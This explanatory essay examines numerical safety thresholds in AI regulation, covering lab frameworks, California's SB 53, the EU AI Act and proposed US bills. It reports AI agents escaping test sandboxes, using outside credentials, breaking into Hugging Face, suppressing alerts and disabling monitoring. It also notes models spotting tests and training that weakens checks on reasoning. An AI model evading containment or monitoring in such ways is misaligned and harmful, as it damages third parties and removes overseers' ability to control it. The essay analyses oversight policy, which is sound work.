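In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping people make biological, chemical and similar weapons. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold requiring them, though it had not concluded that it had. In August 2026 OpenAI reasoned similarly about Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Imprecise tests are good enough for this kind of decision because a company that is in doubt applies the safeguard, just as a regulator that is in doubt about a drug withholds approval. The drawback is that a company will sometimes restrict a harmless model.

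Anthropic later relied mainly on the opinions of its staff to resolve doubts about automated research. In its February 2026 system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests) for Opus 4.6, the company acknowledged that the model was too capable for most of the automated tests. It surveyed 16 of its staff, and none thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, a unanimous answer would be compatible with up to about 17 per cent of their colleagues disagreeing. They also worked for the company whose product was under review. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the process was breaking down and might give the wrong answer for the next model.

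Outsiders could not easily repeat the assessment in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR's reviewers had to ask the company more than two dozen questions.

METR's judgement before the release of Mythos 5.2 also had a fairly thin basis. In September, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Its view of the model's abilities came mainly from one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and from a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic.

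METR had much better access for its assessment in November, but the uncertainty remained large. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold of a doubling is in the middle of that range. Cotra, who works at METR, thought the evidence showed that the company had already crossed it. Mowshowitz also notes that a separate estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 if recent internal models are included, so the result depends partly on which models an assessor can see.

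A rule could handle an interval this wide by specifying which end counts, as the FDA's efficacy threshold for COVID-19 vaccines did. If Anthropic's threshold applied once the upper end of the interval reached 2, METR's result would have called for more safeguards. The same result would have put the company clearly below the threshold if the lower end had to reach 2. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which end counts, so the company can decide how much doubt is enough to require more safeguards.

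### A published failure rate without a limit

Anthropic has measured and published a safety-related rate for Mythos 5.2. It put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what the model can reach, and recorded how often the model used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the rate as 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) also reports an improvement in controlled tests.

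None of the six frameworks compared earlier sets a rate at which a model would fail such a test. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the model as low, but that is an overall judgement, and a reader can't tell whether a rate of 6 or 20 per cent would have changed it. A regulator that considered 3.1 per cent too high would have no requirement to cite.

Sample size is not the obstacle to setting a limit here. With a limit of 5 per cent, about 320 independent scenarios would be enough to show that a model with an observed rate of 3.1 per cent was below it. The same test could easily distinguish Mythos 5.2 from Mythos 5, but not from Opus 5.5, because reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 percentage points would take more than 120,000 scenarios for each model.

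Choosing the limit is harder, because the rate was measured in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. If customers run the model 10 million times a year and one run in 1,000 has a similar weakness, a rate of 3.1 per cent would mean 310 incidents a year. Somebody has to decide before the test whether that is acceptable, which depends on how many of the incidents do serious damage. Mythos 5.2 also said that it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, so a pass may show only how a model behaves when it suspects a test.

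### Ways to influence the result

A developer gains from a good score on a safeguard test and may train the model on similar questions. Keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly would make this harder. A developer can also spoil a test unintentionally. Some evaluators look for signs of deception in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, draws attention to training in which the process that graded the model's work could also see this reasoning. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, finding no signs of deception in it becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour.

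A limit on capability reverses the incentive, because a developer that wants to release its model gains from a low score. To measure a model's capability, METR chooses the software that lets the model use tools, adjusts it to remove avoidable failures, and checks that the model had a large enough budget of text to work with. A tester who did these things carelessly would understate the model's capability without falsifying anything. The regulator would therefore have to specify how hard the tester must try, or do the testing itself.

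### Metrics that could carry a limit on capability

Proposals to slow AI development have made developers look for a metric that they could all use. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. If pᵢ is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, then over n tokens

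loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ).

The loss is often reported as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one-eighth has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower values.

Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

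Loss can be measured repeatably. A computer can calculate it over millions of tokens, which leaves little random error, and no human has to judge the answers. Developers' figures would be comparable only if they used the same unseen text and corrected for differences in how they divide text into tokens. Validity is the bigger difficulty. As Kaplan explains, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company that had reached the limit could focus on that stage and produce a much more capable model with the same loss.

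The amount of computation used in training is also easy to define. But Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, so a limit at that level would not have stopped the models trained below it.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that the result depends less on any single set of tasks. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, introduced a statistical method that gives the index better-justified margins of error. But Nguyen and Fithian observe that the index is harder to interpret than a time horizon, since its units have no meaning outside the index. Legislators would struggle to explain why they set the safety limit at one score rather than a slightly higher one.

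Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Of these, the measure of oversight is closest to what Pachocki's milestones would require. A limit on loss can be exact to several decimal places, but it would not restrain developers for long if they could decide for themselves that they had met the milestone for exceeding it.

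### The comparison with early bank and emissions measures

Supporters of numerical thresholds can reply that other regulators also started with crude measures. Reported bank capital and Europe's old laboratory test for cars both missed a lot, but they still gave regulators something to enforce. When Europe added a road test, it started with a conformity factor of 2.1 and later cut it to 1.10. An AI regulator could likewise start with a generous margin and tighten it as tests improve.

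The reply is persuasive for narrow measures of safeguards, such as the share of prohibited requests that a model answers or the share of scenarios in which it leaves its sandbox. Laboratories can already measure these, and a rough limit would at least identify a model like Mythos 5, with a rate of 39 per cent. The test would have to use hidden questions and enough different scenarios, and the legislature would also need to keep an open standard for dangers the test misses.

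The comparison with car emissions testing is less persuasive for dangerous capabilities. Engineers can check a portable exhaust analyser against a better one in a laboratory, because both measure milligrams of the same gas. Nobody has a reference instrument for the ability to help a novice build a weapon, so the error of a proxy test is largely unknown. Europe also had years to refine its road test while cars changed slowly, whereas within months models became too capable for METR's enlarged set of tasks to measure well. Crude measures also did damage while they were in use, because carmakers improved their ratings on the laboratory test much faster than their cars improved on the road.

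## First attempts to enforce AI safety commitments in California

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first US law of its kind, has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company's own wording is therefore legally binding, and the state's Attorney General can sue a company that violates it. The law sets no numerical limit for safeguards, although laboratories can already measure some of them well enough to set a rough one.

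### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, contains several numbers with different functions.

| Number in SB 53 | What it determines |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Which models and developers the law covers |
| More than $500 million in annual revenue | Which of those developers must publish and follow a framework |
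| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | Which risks count as catastrophic |
| 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | How soon a developer must report a critical safety incident |
| $1 million | The maximum penalty for each violation |

The first three are triggers. The deadlines are pass marks, since a developer can miss them, but they apply only to its reporting. The law sets no numerical standard for whether a model is safe enough to release.

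The computation trigger may already be too high. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were below it, including some that advanced the frontier. The law's definition of a frontier model therefore probably excludes them. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition, but the Legislature would have to make the change.

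A large developer's framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company defines its capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. A California State Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill did not set any particular standards for these disclosures. A developer can therefore comply by following a lenient framework. It can also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

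A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of any outside evaluators when it releases a new model. It may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must keep the full information for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The law also protects employees who assess these risks and report violations to the Attorney General, which is useful because outsiders rarely see a company's internal tests.

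Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, and the penalty section includes no power to make a developer change a model or delay its release. The penalties may be too small to deter a large company. Suppose a developer would have to spend $20 million to follow its framework, and there is an even chance that a court would penalise it for not doing so. The expected penalty would exceed the cost only if the court counted more than 40 violations (0.5 × 40 × $1 million = $20 million). The law does not specify how to count violations.

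### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute came about six weeks after the law took effect, over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that this was the first release it was treating as High in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. The company listed precautions that included safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities (Fortune, 2026).

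The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had left out another set of safeguards. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the High classification should also have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. If the group was right, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53.

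OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only when a model had High cybersecurity capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the new model's safety report. OpenAI added that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, that its internal experts agreed, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy.

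Critics were not persuaded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also thought OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before releasing the model.

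OpenAI assumed that the model had reached the cybersecurity threshold, although it had no definitive evidence. It also lacked a definitive test for long-range autonomy, but in that case it assumed that the model did not have the capability. That may still be reasonable if the proxy tests left little doubt.

To win a case over this, the Attorney General would have to persuade a judge that the Midas Project had read the framework correctly or, if the judge preferred OpenAI's reading, prove that the model had long-range autonomy. A numerical definition of long-range autonomy, such as a METR time horizon above eight hours, could have helped with that proof, although the wide margins of error would have left room for argument. To prevent the dispute over how to read the framework, OpenAI needed only to state clearly whether one condition was enough or both had to hold. The case is therefore better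 evidence for clear drafting than for numerical thresholds in particular.

The ambiguity may be a weaker defence for OpenAI than it was for General Electric in its case against the EPA. General Electric had to work out what an agency's rule meant, whereas OpenAI wrote this rule and could have amended it before the release. SB 53's good-faith exception might not help either, because it covers statements and does not mention failures to follow a framework. But a judge might hesitate to penalise a company for acting on a plausible reading of an ambiguous rule, and no court has considered the question.

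SB 53 also gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since precise promises are easier for the state to enforce. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires little more than that a company choose its own voluntary safety plan and be honest about it.

The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public finding or penalty has followed. Outsiders can't tell whether the office chose not to act, is still investigating or concluded that OpenAI complied. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for models used at large scale inside the company.

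### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's next allegations, in September, required less interpretation. In May OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet its legal duties. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework commits the company to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI is supposed to assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, with different safeguards required at each tier. But it published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, for GPT-5.6 itself in July or for GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counted at least three violations of SB 53 during the year.

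OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the newer document as explaining how its practices align with regulatory requirements. This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, which both documents cover, but less convincing for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of that risk, according to the Midas Project.

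Anyone can check this allegation by looking for the tiers in the system cards, so the state would not need a performance threshold to prove it. Even if OpenAI had assigned the tiers privately, withholding them could be a violation too, because SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise the results of its framework assessments when it releases a model.

The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted one violation for each release, or $12 million if it counted one for each of the twelve missing tiers. OpenAI could easily correct the omission by publishing the tiers, but the public would learn only how the company rated its own models. The state had announced no outcome by November, when it sued OpenAI under other laws over a different problem.

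### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests at OpenAI escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's estimate that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets, but the company found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

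OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, though SB 53 did not require it to report anything. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California took the position that the intrusion did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The law requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", and the table compares the four kinds of critical safety incident with what happened.

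| Kind of incident | Harm or risk required | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Far below either figure, on the reported facts |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
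| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last kind of incident does not require harm to anyone, but the state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this demonstrated a materially greater risk of a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe by the same two figures. It exempts deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation is designed to draw out this kind of deception, and a test of hacking skills would not obviously qualify.

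In this case, a numerical threshold meant that a legal duty did not cover a serious problem. The threshold of 50 people or $1 billion may be sensible for deciding which dangers a company's framework must address, since the company has to consider harms that have not yet happened. It works badly as a condition for reporting an incident, because reports are mainly useful for warning of worse incidents to come. Reported bank capital has the same weakness as a warning signal.

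The gap affected more than one incident. The state says OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. A lower threshold might have brought the rest to the attention of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports. The public would have learned less, because the reports are confidential and the office publishes only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027.

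However, a lower threshold would not have compelled a fix, because it only triggers a duty to report. The rest of SB 53 still applied despite the high threshold, so OpenAI had to follow its own framework, including anything it had promised about models that circumvent oversight during internal use.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the narrower law a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, two years earlier.

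### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, described OpenAI as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. It defined a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

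This definition would very probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, and it contains no number. An investigator would need to establish whether an agent could get past another company's security and reach confidential data, but would not have to estimate the damage in dollars. The word "could" also extends the definition to near misses. But the proposal might not cover an agent that disabled its own developer's monitoring without affecting anyone else. It also concentrates on monitoring and security during development and does not specify how often a model may fail before its developer must stop testing it.

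OpenAI may also gain commercially from stricter rules. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could form a "moat" that protects established developers from smaller rivals. He accepted, however, that the rules' protections might be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom in 2025 that early-stage companies often cannot afford such costs. This concern is weaker if the new duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as the framework duty does now.

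According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI also said in the request that its stricter security for training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If a fix brought such costs and delays, a $1 million penalty alone would give a developer little reason to make it.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

SB 53's duties add to those under other laws, so the state could use older and broader statutes. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that he served OpenAI with a subpoena for information on 30 September. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

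The suit relies on two open-ended legal standards. California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and its public-nuisance law covers interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people. Neither law sets a figure for how secure an AI test must be. At a press conference, Bonta described the law's requirement as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

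The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the state, the company removed protections from its experimental models and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It learned of the intrusion only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by describing its test environments as secure and closely monitored, failed to follow its own internal policies, and obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

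OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. OpenAI said its response had included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

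The first part of this reply is somewhat persuasive because Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's disclosure. If even careful developers lose control of agents, it is harder to show that one of them acted unreasonably. But all three companies could have been careless, and common practice would not excuse a false statement about how closely OpenAI monitored its tests.

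The claim about misleading statements is probably easier to prove than the nuisance claim, because a court can compare what OpenAI said about its tests with what happened in them, without deciding how safe they should have been. For the nuisance claim, the state has to connect a break-in that reached five datasets with a danger to the wider public. It points to possible attacks on power grids, hospitals and financial institutions, but a judge may want stronger evidence that such attacks are likely. Courts have few precedents for treating AI testing as a public nuisance, so both sides have reason to be unsure of the outcome. In the contest model, this uncertainty makes a firm more likely to fight.

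Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Boone notes that Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a later research report which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. OSHA similarly used SeaWorld's own records. When reporting is largely voluntary, using disclosures as evidence can discourage openness, because a developer that publishes less gives the state less to use against it. A reporting duty that covered near misses would reduce the advantage of publishing less.

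The state is seeking orders that would require OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance, along with restitution, the surrender of related profits and civil penalties. The penalties are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, but how a court would count violations is uncertain. If it counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million misled customers, the maximum would be $5 billion, which would give OpenAI a strong reason to settle.

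The requested orders matter more than the penalties for compelling a fix. An order to maintain "adequate" safeguards could be too vague to enforce, as in *LabMD*, although that federal ruling does not bind a California court. The judge could avoid this problem by ordering specific steps, such as keeping cybersecurity tests off the internet, notifying the state within 24 hours when an agent escapes, and letting an outside inspector examine the monitoring records. An inspector could check all of these without a numerical limit on how often agents may escape. SB 53 includes no power to order changes, but the Unfair Competition Law could fill that gap, since a judge could probably treat a proven breach of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice.

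No court has yet ruled on any of this. Bonta repeated the main accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), but the latest reported step in court is the filing of the complaint. The state sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, so the lack of a numerical threshold did not prevent it from acting fairly quickly. However, it has not yet obtained a fix. In August, before the formal investigation began, OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. It can reverse those changes unless a judge or a settlement makes them binding.

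## What the EU's AI Act and proposed AI laws would let a regulator order

SB 53 doesn't let California order changes to a model, so the state has to ask a court for them under general business law. The European Commission can already order such changes from many of the same companies, and legislators in Sacramento and Washington have proposed giving regulators a similar power. Most of the numbers in these laws and bills determine when a rule applies. What a regulator could order depends mainly on open-ended standards, or on pass marks that haven't been written yet.

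### The European Union's AI Act

Crossing the Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations triggers its strictest duties. A developer whose model crosses it has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties, for instance because of its capabilities or the number of businesses that use it. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, the EU covers more models and a wider set of harms than any US state.

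The duties that follow are loosely worded. The Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity, for example, and does not define how much risk may remain after mitigation. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance published in July 2025, leaves developers to set that limit. A developer that signs the Code must write acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, usually as tiers of capability. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer must also allow a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model.

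If a signatory sets a limit that a model may help at most 10 per cent of novices through a simulated weapons task, then releases one that helps 15 per cent, the Commission could prove the breach from the developer's own results. If the developer had set the limit at 40 per cent, the Commission would have to argue that the limit itself was inappropriate, and the two sides' experts would probably disagree. The Code therefore encourages measurable thresholds but gives developers a reason to set them leniently. Signing is also optional, and Meta refused in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other way.

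Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", the Commission can request mitigation, and it can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore in effect order fixes under an open standard, much as American regulators can under the bar on vehicle defects.

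The size of the potential fine makes up for some of the vagueness in the legal standard. Suppose that withdrawing a model would cost a developer €500 million and contesting the request would cost €50 million. If the developer's turnover is €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion. In the contest model, the developer should comply if it thinks the Commission has more than about a 26 per cent chance of winning. But the Commission may impose far less than the maximum, and no court has yet interpreted "serious and substantiated concern".

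### The planned investigations and the research exemption

The first test may come soon. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reported that the Commission had earlier asked how the two companies contain and test their models, and that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the law's scope.

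Their argument has a clear basis in the text, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. An unreleased model in a hacking test seems to fit. Two other passages favour the Commission. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and agents that break into a real company's systems are arguably operating in them, even if nobody intended it. The Act also requires developers to mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", which would mean little if the Act covered nothing before release. A developer could reply that this duty concerns only models that later reach the market.

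A numerical threshold would not resolve this dispute. Even if the Act limited how often an agent may leave its test environment, Anthropic and OpenAI could still argue that the limit did not apply to unreleased models.

### New York, Illinois and the return of the shutdown order

Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, and Illinois's SB 315 of 2026 rely on published safety frameworks. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois requires third-party evaluation; according to CSIS, New York's legislators dropped that requirement after fierce opposition. An outside evaluator makes it easier to establish what a model did, but if the only standard is the company's own framework, the evaluator has no independent limit to compare the result with.

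Neither law gives regulators the power to shut a model down. California's vetoed SB 1047 had contained a shutdown provision, and CSIS concluded that the idea had lost support. Within weeks, however, two members of Congress, one from each party, revived it. They proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after the Hugging Face intrusion. MacKenzie explains in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* that developers would have to keep the technical ability to shut their models down, and the federal government could require a shutdown in the face of catastrophic risks.

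The duty to keep an off switch is easy to enforce because an inspector can ask for a demonstration. It would also suit a numerical threshold, such as a maximum number of minutes to stop every running copy of a model. The power to order a shutdown is harder to use because the government would have to decide, possibly within hours, whether a risk was catastrophic.

### Proposals in California and Congress

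By December 2026, the main American proposals went well beyond publishing frameworks. The table draws on the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), local reporting about a bill that followed it, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which compares three federal bills.

| Proposal | What developers would have to meet | What the government could order |
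|---|---|---|
| California recommendations | Baseline standards set by the state | Immediate shutdown in an emergency, and caps on AI self-improvement |
| California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Limits on self-improvement, adjusted every quarter | Limits on research and delays to the internal use of new models |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Blocking of dangerous models |
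| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Refusal of approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards, and possibly bounds on the growth of capabilities | Blocking of a release, and emergency halts |

California's recommendations, published on 18 November, would stop companies choosing their own standards. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations had asked for the same change at federal level in a letter to Senate leaders. The governor's summary gives no numerical values for the baseline standards, so they could be pass marks, required procedures or more words like "adequate". Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

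Outside auditors might not supply the missing values. A California State Assembly analysis of a bill on AI auditors describes a state commission that would write minimum standards and more demanding advanced ones. The minimum standards would cover whether a system meets California's legal requirements. If those requirements set no limit on risk, an auditor could certify that a developer had complied without finding that its model was safe enough.

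#### The cap on self-improvement

The Keeping Human Control of AI Act comes closest to setting a pass mark. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta. It covers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power a developer may devote to this work and impose a waiting period before the developer may use a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter. Developers would publish monthly reports on their use of computing power, for independent evaluators to verify. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories.

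Focal News gave a different account a day later in *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), reporting that the office could set limits only after a finding that AI is advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. To enforce a standing cap, the state would need to prove only that a developer had exceeded its share. If a finding has to come first, the state would first have to show that an open standard had been met, and the numerical limit would become part of the remedy, like the limit on Wells Fargo's growth.

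A share of computing power is easier to measure than a dangerous capability, but capping the share doesn't limit the total amount of self-improvement work. A developer capped at 20 per cent can double its stock of chips and do twice as much of this work without breaking the rule, and better algorithms have a similar effect. If a developer's effective computing power grows ninefold a year, it grows by about 73 per cent in a quarter. To keep the effective amount of self-improvement work constant, the office would have to cut the cap from 20 per cent to about 11.5 per cent within three months, and keep cutting it at that rate.

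The cap also needs a definition of self-improvement. An AI agent that designs a new training method clearly counts, but one that fixes a bug in the training software might not, and developers would have good reason to classify work as ordinary engineering. A second bill, from State Senator Jerry McNerney, would temporarily pause all self-improvement research. Lawmakers would not have to choose a percentage, but the definition would matter even more because any research that met it would be illegal during the pause. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the legislative package also covers safety standards and emergency shutdown plans.

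#### The federal bills

All three federal bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what the regulator would have to prove. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards, so a developer could contest a decision to block its model by arguing that it had broken no rule. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so doubt would count against the developer, as it does against applicants for drug approval. Hashim and colleagues regard the approval requirement as formalising what the Trump administration already does.

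The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would give the government the most ways to set numerical thresholds. Models would have to meet government standards, and government evaluators inside the companies would test them before internal or external use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". If companies propose their own bounds, their effect would depend largely on whether the Center can reject lenient ones. The Center would also need a measure of capability that holds up in court, and existing measures of AI progress might not.

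Emergency halts would be available almost immediately, but most of the Act would not take effect for 18 months. If the time horizons that METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. Any number that Congress wrote into the statute would be badly out of date before it applied. This is a good reason to let the regulator set the numbers, but not a reason to omit them.

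### Numbers that researchers have proposed

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, want to start with how much risk society will accept. Their example is a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of a set amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider such thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, but base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set the acceptable level of risk.

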